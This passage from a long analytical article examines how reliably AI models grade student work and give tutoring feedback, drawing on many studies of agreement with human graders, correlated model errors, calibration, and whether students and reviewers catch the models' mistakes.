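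The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all graders give identical marks. With the broad rubric, the four instructors' reliability was 0.93 for whether the student recognized constant acceleration but only 0.41 for how well the student did the mathematics. Adding GPT-4o changed these to 0.90 and 0.51. For total scores, the instructors' reliability was 0.88 with the broad rubric and 0.94 with the checklist. Adding GPT-4o gave 0.89 with the broad rubric and 0.90 to 0.92 with the checklist, when its prompt contained no graded example.

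Those figures make GPT-4o look slightly better than it was, because they measure the reliability of the whole group's average mark, which rises as the group grows. Adding a fifth instructor as consistent as the other four would have raised 0.88 to about 0.90 and 0.94 to about 0.95. GPT-4o was therefore about as consistent as another instructor on the broad rubric and somewhat less consistent on the checklist.

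Partly right answers caused the most disagreement. Including one graded example with full marks in the prompt made GPT-4o much worse at grading them. It gave one student an average of 3 to 6 points out of 20, depending on the settings, while the instructors gave 14.5. Tang and colleagues recommend that a person review answers that show partial understanding. Their study is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem isn't limited to AI, since the instructors also disagreed with each other most about these answers under the broad rubric.

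Essays leave even more to judgment. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, found that agreement depends heavily on context. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found that it can vary considerably even within one subject. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best weighted kappa, including averages of the three models, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

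On average, each model's marks were less than 5 points out of 100 below the human ones, but the models gave work that people had marked below 50 about 12 points too many, and first-class work about 12 points too few. Where human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by about 3. Some of this comes from chance in the human marks, because an essay that one person happened to mark too high will look undermarked when anyone else marks it. Still, the models' marks were bunched much more tightly than the human ones at all three universities.

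The models' grades were also very stable. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark a sample of assignments five times, 87% to 99% stayed in the same degree class. Repeatability like that in the Belgian geometry exam is therefore useful, but it is weak evidence that the grades are right.

### Arithmetic and children's drawings

In *Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 288 handwritten arithmetic answers by middle-school students in Ghana with 95% accuracy. The three other models scored 77% to 84%. Since about half the answers were wrong, chance agreement was about 50%, and Gemini's kappa comes to (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.90.

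The same four models did far worse on 150 drawings by American elementary-school students, such as a number line showing how to round 26 to the nearest ten. They were right 61% to 64% of the time, with kappas from 0.15 to 0.38. When they also had a teacher's neutral description of the drawing, they were right 72% to 75% of the time, with kappas from 0.43 to 0.47, so misreading the picture was a large part of the problem.

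Henkel and colleagues consider the models' agreement with the final grades too low for use in schools without a teacher. Two expert teachers had at first agreed on only 76% of the drawings, with a kappa of 0.45, but this doesn't show that the models with descriptions grade as well as people. The study compared the teachers only with each other, while it compared the models with the final grades, after a third teacher had resolved the disagreements.

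Later results on drawings from the same source are more worrying. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about 2,030 images of students' work. Every model described work that contained a mistake less accurately than correct work. For work on the same problem, the gap was 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap remained when a researcher neatly redrew a sample of the images, so messy handwriting doesn't explain it.

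The models sometimes seem to have described what a student with the correct answer would have drawn. In one case, a student drew 12 squares to show cups of red paint, and a model counted 9, the number in the correct solution. Lucy and colleagues examined four models more closely and found that about three in ten of the models' wrong descriptions of faulty work matched correct students' work. Some models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about whether a student had done a particular step correctly.

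A good average can therefore hide a higher error rate for the students who most need help. Current models may well do better, since grading of the ETH engine diagram has improved so much. But that diagram had a detailed rubric and came from university students, so it's a poor guide to how a model would grade a seven-year-old's number line.

### Feedback students can contest and scores teachers can change

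Using a model's output directly is easier to justify when nothing permanent depends on it. Levine and colleagues tested an AI grader in PrairieLearn, an online platform for assignments and exams, on 600 photographed solutions to five university problems. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric decisions, and 87% of its errors came from misreading the photograph. Levine and colleagues think fast feedback on practice work is worth the occasional mistake if students know that mistakes can happen. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it, because no student saw the model's grades.

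In a course of about 30 engineering students in Slovenia, Perš and colleagues used a system that graded eight weekly quizzes and sent each student a detailed report. Students could complain about a grade, and the lecturer set the official grades by hand. Of the 14 students who answered a survey, ten said they benefited from the system, but only six thought its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. Their most common concern was that it missed answers.

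A tutor could handle complaints in much the same way. In the tank example, the student whose answer of 6 was marked wrong could press a button and explain that each gridline is two liters. The tutor would then keep that mark off her record until a teacher had checked it. Her classmate, who was praised for answering 3, has no reason to complain.

On the Belgian exam too, errors that had lowered a student's score were generally corrected when the student reviewed the graded copy, but nobody reported an error in their own favor. In the PrairieLearn study, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly gave credit about 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld it. At that ratio, complaints from students who unfairly lost points could correct at most about 29% of the errors. A teacher would have to look for the rest, perhaps by checking a random sample of the answers the model marked correct.

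Teachers can easily correct provisional scores. If the model grades by separate criteria, the teacher can read its reason for each decision and reverse one without regrading the whole answer. The software then recalculates the total score and the learner model from the corrected record. This doesn't undo the time the student has already spent on problems assigned because of the wrong score.

A school can also have people grade first and then use the model to find large disagreements with their grades. Schaus and Ronval suggest this use, which would have caught the full marks given to a blank page.

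## Does agreement between models show that an answer is right?

Comparing a model's grades with a person's requires a person, but software can compare models with each other at any hour. It can ask one model repeatedly or ask several models, then withhold any output on which the results disagree. Croteau and Heffernan want tutoring systems to use a model's output only where it is stable across runs and other models agree with it. This rule protects students only if models that agree are usually right.

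### What a tutor can compare without a key

In the tank example, where the correct answer is 6, a system could check for agreement by asking one model three times, by comparing answers from several models, or by counting how many models match the answer key. If every model misreads each gridline as one liter, every run gives 3, and only the comparison with the key reveals the mistake.

A photographed worksheet comes without an answer key, so a tutor can only check whether answers match each other. Croteau and Heffernan's figures on agreement all depend on a key. Even their measure of stability across runs is the share of items that a model got right in all three runs or in none, so three different wrong answers or three refusals count as stable. Their results can help a publisher vet items in advance, but they don't measure how often matching answers to a live question are right.

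### Items that most models solve

Croteau and Heffernan use Cohen's kappa to measure how far two models succeed on the same items. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the counts are:

| | GPT-4o solved it | GPT-4o did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 solved it | 118 | 42 | 160 |
| GPT-4.1 did not | 15 | 201 | 216 |
| Total | 133 | 243 | 376 |

The two models had the same result on 118 + 201 = 319 items, or 84.8%. If their successes were unrelated, both would solve (160 ÷ 376) × (133 ÷ 376) = 15.1% of items and both would fail on (216 ÷ 376) × (243 ÷ 376) = 37.1%, so they would match on 52.2% by chance. Kappa is therefore

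(0.848 − 0.522) ÷ (1 − 0.522) = 0.68

This is the highest kappa for any pair of the six models. The average is 0.54, and the lowest is 0.39, for Grok 2 and o4-mini. A high kappa does not mean high accuracy, though, since 201 of the 319 matching results were on items that neither model solved.

All six models solved 76 items, and exactly five solved another 31. A rule requiring at least five of the six models to solve an item therefore passes 107 of the 376 items (28.5%) and leaves 269 to guardrails. All six models failed on 113 of those. If the models' successes were independent, we would expect all six to solve about two items and all six to fail on about 11. The actual numbers are much larger because some figures are easy for all of these models and others are hard for all of them. This is the best argument for the rule, since when one model fails on an item, the others are more likely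 to fail too.

The rule also blocks at least half of the items that o4-mini, the best of the six models, solved. It solved 217, and between 110 and 141 of those are among the 269 blocked items. A publisher with an answer key could simply use o4-mini on the items it gets right. Croteau and Heffernan want more models so that the result depends less on sampling luck and one model's quirks, which is a fair reason, but it has to be weighed against the number of solved items the rule blocks.

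### Solving an item and judging work on it

Passing the five-of-six rule means that most of the models produced the right final answer, but not that they can find a mistake partway through a student's work or decide whether an unusual method is valid. Croteau and Heffernan didn't test either ability.

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes the link between solving problems and assessing solutions as strong but incomplete. A tutor based on GPT-4 sometimes solved a problem correctly but picked the wrong step as the first error in someone else's solution. At other times, it failed to solve the problem but correctly judged that the other person's solution had no errors. Strict scoring explains part of this, since in at least one case the tutor made a sound criticism but named a different step from the one in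 the answer key. In physics, Donaldson and colleagues found that models that were better at solving diagram problems made only slightly smaller errors when grading flawed handwritten solutions.

*MalruleLib* (2026) tests whether models can follow a student's faulty rule. For example, a student who doesn't multiply the 4 in 2(x + 4) = 18 gets x = 7. If she makes the same mistake on 3(x + 3) = 24, she gets 7 again, but the right answer is 5. Models were far better at solving such problems than at predicting the answer a misconception would produce. The paper suggests that training pushes models to correct mistakes and rarely has them carry one through. When a new problem closely resembled the example, however, some models reproduced the mistake more reliably than they solved the problem.

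A model can also read a student's work correctly and still misjudge it. On the handwritten arithmetic from Ghana, Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's grading accuracy was 7 percentage points below its reading accuracy, because it marked too many correct answers wrong. Lucy and colleagues found lower accuracy on mistaken work, but the five-of-six rule passes or fails each item as a whole, so an item can pass and still be risky for the students who get it wrong.

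### Stable answers that are wrong

GPT-4o was consistent on 82.5% of the middle-school items, but it was more often consistently wrong than consistently right. It solved 113 items in all three runs and 197 in none.

| Model | Right in all 3 runs | Mixed | Right in none | Failures among consistent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 177 | 79 | 120 | 40% |
| o3 | 164 | 79 | 133 | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 130 | 62 | 184 | 59% |
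| Grok 4 | 126 | 55 | 195 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 113 | 66 | 197 | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 101 | 59 | 216 | 68% |

The two most accurate models were the least consistent because they sometimes succeeded on items that the weaker models always failed.

How much repeated runs help depends on whether a model makes the same errors each time. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If every run has an independent 70% chance of being right on each item, the majority of seven runs will be right 87% of the time. If the model always solves 70% of items and always makes the same mistake on the other 30%, seven runs are no better than one. Real models fall between the two. Pardos and Bhandari nearly eliminated ChatGPT's algebra errors by taking the most common of ten solutions, presumably because the errors differed from run to run. But in the physics exam that GPT-4 graded ten times, one faulty transcription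 could affect all ten scores.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether answers that models repeat more often are more likely to be right. Fifty-three people on a graduate course put difficult questions to three OpenAI models 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. The questions were four-option science questions and competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Ding then compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. Across twelve comparisons, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

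That lowest figure is for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, on the science questions. At least 80% of its runs agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was right in 52% of those. Its majority answer was right 48% of the time overall, so an answer with strong agreement was only slightly more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 mini's runs agreed this strongly less often, but when they did, the majority answer was right 64% of the time. Asking the mini model to work step by step raised that to 72%.

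School questions are much easier than these, and a model that is nearly always right will nearly always be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. A few of the science questions may also have wrong answer keys. Part of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. Questions with numerical answers don't have this problem. For each model, the correlation was higher on the competition mathematics (0.31 to 0.59), probably because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number. Agreement on the tank problem should therefore be stronger evidence than agreement on option C, but it is still weak evidence if the models have all misread the scale in the same way.

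### Different models, the same mistakes

Asking a different model should help if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

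We'd expect people to share some of these errors too, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and a mistake in the answer key makes every good model look wrong in the same way. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and that more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a tutor that uses them may still have fewer shared errors in total, but the remaining mistakes are harder to find by asking another good model.

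Shared errors also distort grading when one model's answers are used as the answer key for another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers they had in common. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A tutor that has to write its own key for a photographed worksheet will likewise accept any student's mistake that matches its own.

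Ding's small comparison of models from different companies also suggests that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. On 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as chance predicted. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 of 12, which could be due to chance.

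A larger panel adds less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated ones are worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A unanimous verdict from this panel could therefore be wrong up to 15% of the time. About half of the confusions on those 51 items came from a shared tendency to choose the label "contradiction" too readily.

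### Scoring the same work several times

Grading adds another difficulty, because a rubric has to be interpreted and a model may interpret it the same way every time. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested repeated scoring at Khan Academy on 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Three trained people judged whether each student had met two or three criteria, and the majority decided. Four models made the same judgments once, three, five or seven times, with little or no reasoning beforehand. All figures in the table are kappas.

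| Model | Agreement with itself over 7 scorings | Agreement with people, 1 scoring | Agreement with people, majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Repeating the scoring produced no statistically significant gain because each model's scores varied too little for averaging to help. The models with the most consistent scores were also not the ones that agreed most with people. The money is better spent on a better model. Seven scorings by GPT-5.4 would cost about $22.50 per thousand judgments and reach 0.714, while a single scoring by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a low reasoning setting, cost $3.88 and reached 0.794.

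The result for handwritten exams is similar. When Schaus and Ronval averaged four gradings of the Belgian geometry exam, the typical difference from the human total was 1.87 points out of 40, compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for the individual gradings. Frohn also describes a study by Xue and colleagues (2026), in which five scorings by one model improved agreement with people by less than 1%. Combining five different models helped more, though agreement remained modest.

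*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an extreme case in two small models. One of them, Llama 3 8B, gave 97.3% of 300 short texts the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. The nine human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the model's low correlation with them.

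In essay scoring, the constant part of a model's error can be very large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing by correlation would hardly see a difference between them. One or two scorings were enough to make each model's score reproducible, and Sunkavalli notes that repeating the scoring after that makes a biased estimate more precise.

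Pooling the models wouldn't remove this bias either. Eleven of the twelve were harsher than the human graders, so their combined average would still be about 88 points below the human scores. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their graders, so they are a rough standard. But on American essays with two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

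### What disagreement can still catch

Defenders of agreement checks can accept all of this and still argue that disagreement is useful. If a question has one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The tutoring system can detect this without an answer key by making a second model call.

How much it learns depends on the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for shared mistakes. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that two models accept a wrong student answer, and let *r* be the correlation between those errors. The chance that both accept it is

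*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of wrong answers and the other accepts 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 2% of wrong answers, so the weaker model catches 80% of the better one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 6.3%, and the weaker model catches only 37% of the better one's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 freely downloadable models and, with one of their methods, found that average correlation for pairs from the same family. For pairs from different families, the average was 0.26. In the example, this lower correlation would reduce the mistakes both models accept from 6.3% to 5.1%. In their tests, mixing families made even less difference. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second model usually helps more than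 choosing one from a different family.

Across the tests, disagreement between the models revealed about two-fifths of the better model's errors. The share should be lower for an AI tutor, because that figure comes from classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. When the models' own yes-or-no answers were compared, the typical share on three of the datasets was 1%, 3% and 16%, partly because the models answered yes far too often.

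Correcting for a model's tendency to say yes helps, and so does looking for contradictions. A tutor can ask separately whether a solution is correct and whether it contains an error. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the excess of yes answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. However, the check can't find a consistent mistake. A model that has misread the tank's scale will say that 3 is correct and 6 is not, without contradicting itself.

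Even when disagreement reveals an error, the tutor must still work out which model made it. Levine and colleagues found no consistent pattern of strictness or leniency across models and questions, though they had expected some of their graders to show one. Such a pattern would have let software settle disagreements or choose which ones to flag. Perš and colleagues send an exam to a person when their model graders disagree by more than a set amount, which makes sense as long as nobody treats the remaining exams as checked.

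Agreement can also save money. Ding simulated a system that stops repeating a question to a model once the model's answers have clearly converged. The system used 60% fewer runs than always asking 50 times, and its majority answers were wrong just as often.

### Calibrating against human scores

Agreement between models is much more useful once people have measured how often it indicates a right answer on the material at hand. A teacher can check 100 random answers on which the models agreed. If she finds 12 wrong, the school knows that agreement is too weak a reason to skip review. If she finds none, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Cong and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they used human grades to rescale agreement between runs.

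Human scores can also correct a model that grades too harshly or leniently. In the simplest version, a teacher and the model both score a sample of essays, and the school adds the average difference to all the model's later scores. Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays. Averaged across the models, the typical error was 191 points out of 1,000 without correction. A sample of 10 essays reduced it to 167, 30 essays to 162, and 100 essays to 160. A straight-line adjustment, which also corrects scores that are bunched too tightly, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays.

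Most of the error remained because the models and the human graders disagreed about which essays were better, and adding the same number to every score can't change that. The correction still had a large effect on which essays passed at a mark of 600. Under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, 56% of all essays failed despite a passing human score. After correction with 100 essays, that fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

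A correction may stop working when the task or model changes. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric for the American essays, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient changed considerably. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the Brazilian scores by an average of 133 points, which a school tracking its students over the year could mistake for a sharp decline in their writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

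## Do students and supervisors notice the model's errors?

Some errors will pass every automatic check, so only a person can catch them. If students catch most of these errors, the AI tutor's hints can have looser guardrails, because a student who sees that a hint is wrong can ignore it. Sending doubtful answers to supervisors protects students less than it seems to if the supervisors miss many of the errors.

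### Two experiments with wrong help

Two studies from 2025 gave learners wrong help on purpose, and their results look like opposites.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot for introductory statistics. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes the setup. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or use search engines. Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

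Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so 15% could be too low. But the accuracy figures limit how many learners can have been unharmed by the errors. If the unharmed learners did as well as the error-free group and the others got every problem wrong, the unharmed learners would make up between 38% (25 ÷ 66) and 50% (30 ÷ 60) of the total. The real share is probably smaller, because some learners who believed the chatbot would still have got a few problems right.

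In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received model-written feedback that was wrong 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, depending on the group, and the fourth received no feedback. Learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson.

In a study by Steinbach and colleagues, learners whose feedback was always right and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly, and both gained significantly more than learners without feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those whose feedback was always wrong spent longer on the task and were more confused than those without feedback. The researchers suggest that learners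 noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. Their summary contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback, so that result is best left aside.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared wrong help with right help, while the clearest result from Steinbach and colleagues compares wrong help with no help. Bad feedback can be better than none and still be worse than good feedback. Steinbach and colleagues had about 63 learners in each group, so a direct comparison of the 0% and 100% groups could easily miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

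The repeated questions are a weaker explanation, because the group without feedback also saw its questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why the other groups gained more. Repetition does make the gains harder to interpret, since a learner may do better the second time just because she has had time to think about the question, and she can work out two particular questions without learning the method behind them.

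How obvious the errors were probably matters most. A learner can redo the arithmetic in a worked solution and see that it is wrong, but someone new to statistics can't tell a false statement about what a test shows from a true one. Feedback that is wrong every time also gives a learner twelve chances to discover that she shouldn't trust it. If it is wrong half the time, she may realize that it contains mistakes but still not know which messages to ignore. That would fit the poor result at 50%, although a significant gain in one group and a nonsignificant gain in another can easily differ by chance.

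Open chat also makes errors harder to catch. Learners can compare feedback on a problem with their own work, but they tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know. The study by Li and colleagues was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so the learners who met errors may have differed from the others in other ways, but only a large difference would cut accuracy by more than half.

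The last explanation is that a learner who copies a wrong answer gets the practice problem wrong but might still recover before a later test. In the Turkish trial of GPT-4 tutors, practice scores and exam scores moved in opposite directions for one group. However, Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, which is learners' belief that they can do the work.

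The studies suggest that an error can help a learner who catches it but harms one who doesn't. Most tutors in use are more like the statistics chatbot, because they are fluent, usually right, and take questions from people who don't know the answer. Neither study tested a tutor that is wrong only a few percent of the time. Students using one would see fewer errors but would also have less reason to check its answers.

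### Which students catch errors

In the mathematics experiment, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback. Some of the statistics learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they knew, which works poorly for someone who knows little or misunderstands the material.

The same is true of children. In a primary school experiment, 77 children in Years 3 to 5 worked with a Pepper robot that used ChatGPT to answer mathematics questions. Most children in every year group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is more encouraging than the statistics study. But the children who couldn't answer the questions themselves, and so most needed the tutor, were worse at spotting its errors.

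In the statistics study, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were also less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell further among women and among people who knew less statistics. Tiffany Li suggests keeping such chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics and are preparing for a test. That would reduce the harm, but students would not have the tutor early in the course, when they are most likely to be stuck.

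Trust also matters, and too much or too little can do harm. The statistics learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information, found that trusting the chatbot made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, students followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13 cases and rejected one and answered correctly in only nine. They ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 cases. The study takes the difference between 46 and 13 as evidence that students didn't rely on ChatGPT too much, but that comparison depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong.

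A student can even give up a correct answer. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a participant who solved a game theory problem correctly but changed the answer after a model suggested a wrong one. In the tank example, the student who typed 6 could also change her answer when the tutor tells her to look at the graph again.

Students who notice errors may not report them, so a school that counts complaints may miss these errors. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found that computer science students usually explained a tutor's mistakes away or played them down, especially if the tutor corrected itself. In one case, an AI tutor accepted a student's statement that a program removed "non-string variables," when it removed string variables. The student realized this only after seeing model answers, and called the mistake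 "expected."

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they spot a model's errors. A little under half of the usable comments described checking the answer in some way. The rest described impressions, such as an answer that seemed illogical, too general or too long. Of the comments about checking, 30% described going back to the same model, for example to ask the question again or to ask how confident it was. Checks like these won't reveal a mistake that the model repeats.

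### Warnings, hedges and shorter replies

The simplest remedy is a notice that the tutor can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. The students practiced systems of equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other saw a message asking them only to read his guidance carefully.

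Students who saw the warning about Maddox asked him for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). Their error rates and time per step did not differ significantly. Nagashima and colleagues think the warning may have made students more reflective, but it didn't lead them to ask Maddox for less help. The experiment doesn't test whether a warning helps students detect errors, because people wrote all of Maddox's hints in advance and the hints contained no errors.

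A result from outside tutoring is more encouraging. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that, in a health-related classification task, 93% of participants who saw a warning said afterward that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who saw no warning. This doesn't show that the warned participants noticed more of the errors, or the right ones. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

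In a later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. When it always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers. The effects on learning were mixed, partly because some learners stopped using the chatbot and didn't put the same effort into the work in other ways. Shorter replies made learners better at detecting errors in logic but didn't lead them to consult other resources more.

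A student who sees the same warning on every message can't use it to work out which messages are wrong. Suppose 5 of a tutor's 100 answers are wrong and the warning leads her to reject 20 at random. On average, she will reject one wrong answer and 19 right ones. To help her do better, the tutor has to sound less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, which requires a confidence score that can separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores that researchers have tested for grading do this only moderately well.

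Young students may also understand trust differently from the designers of such signals. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some children built chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy because the chatbots did what their makers intended.

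Teaching people about errors has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons on AI improved how students managed their use of a model in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 preprint in which short training did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested more specific lessons, which described the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. Afterward, people predicted its failures better in 10 subjects but worse in 4, apparently because they applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. "Check how it read the axis" is a narrow instruction, so it may be easier to apply correctly.

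### When reviewers see the model's verdict

A supervisor usually knows more than the student, but she sees the model's suggestion before she has finished forming her own view. This can lead her to accept a wrong suggestion (over-reliance) or to reject a right one and make a mistake as a result (under-reliance).

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both of these with 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants recruited online through Prolific. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of just saying "good job." Each person judged 20 messages under each of five conditions. In four of the conditions, participants also saw GPT-4's verdict, and the researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20.

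| What the reviewer saw | Tutors wrong when AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when AI was right | Tutors' accuracy | Lay people wrong when AI was wrong | Lay people wrong when AI was right | Lay people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 70% | 54% | 22% | 71% |
| Verdict | 66% | 21% | 70% | 76% | 13% | 74% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% | 80% | 12% | 75% |
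| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 20% | 71% | 79% | 10% | 76% |
| All three | 72% | 16% | 73% | 84% | 8% | 77% |

The first row shows how often people made errors on the same kinds of messages when they couldn't see the AI's verdict. They got about half of the AI's hard cases wrong on their own, so the AI didn't cause all the errors counted as over-reliance. Seeing a wrong verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people.

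Neither tutors nor lay people ever reached the 80% that the AI scored alone. When tutors saw the AI's verdicts without explanations, they corrected an average of 1.4 of its 4 wrong verdicts but overturned 3.3 of its 16 right ones. Lay people scored higher mainly because they accepted more of the right verdicts.

This can be turned into a general rule. Let *w* be the share of the model's verdicts that are wrong, *o* the share of those that the reviewer fails to correct, and *u* the share of right verdicts that she spoils. Review improves on the model alone only if

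*w* × (1 − *o*) > (1 − *w*) × *u*

At the tutors' rates in the second row, their review would help only if the model were wrong more than 38% of the time. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers correct a third of its errors, their review helps only if they wrongly change fewer than about 4% of its right verdicts. Under-reliance therefore becomes a bigger part of the problem as models improve.

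Reviewers would probably do better at checking a graph or an equation than they did in this experiment. Whether praise is effective is partly a matter of opinion, and the two experienced tutors who labeled the messages disagreed on some of them (kappa = 0.76) before a third person settled the differences. Some of what counts as under-reliance may therefore be reasonable disagreement. The tutors in the experiment were also young, averaging 22 years old, and typically spent only 6 to 12 seconds on a message.

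Written reasons made tutors significantly more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong, which reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. Highlighting the relevant words had no reliable effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed tutors down, from about 6 seconds per message with the verdict alone to 10 with written reasons and 11 with highlighting.

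### Errors that are too strict and errors that are too lenient

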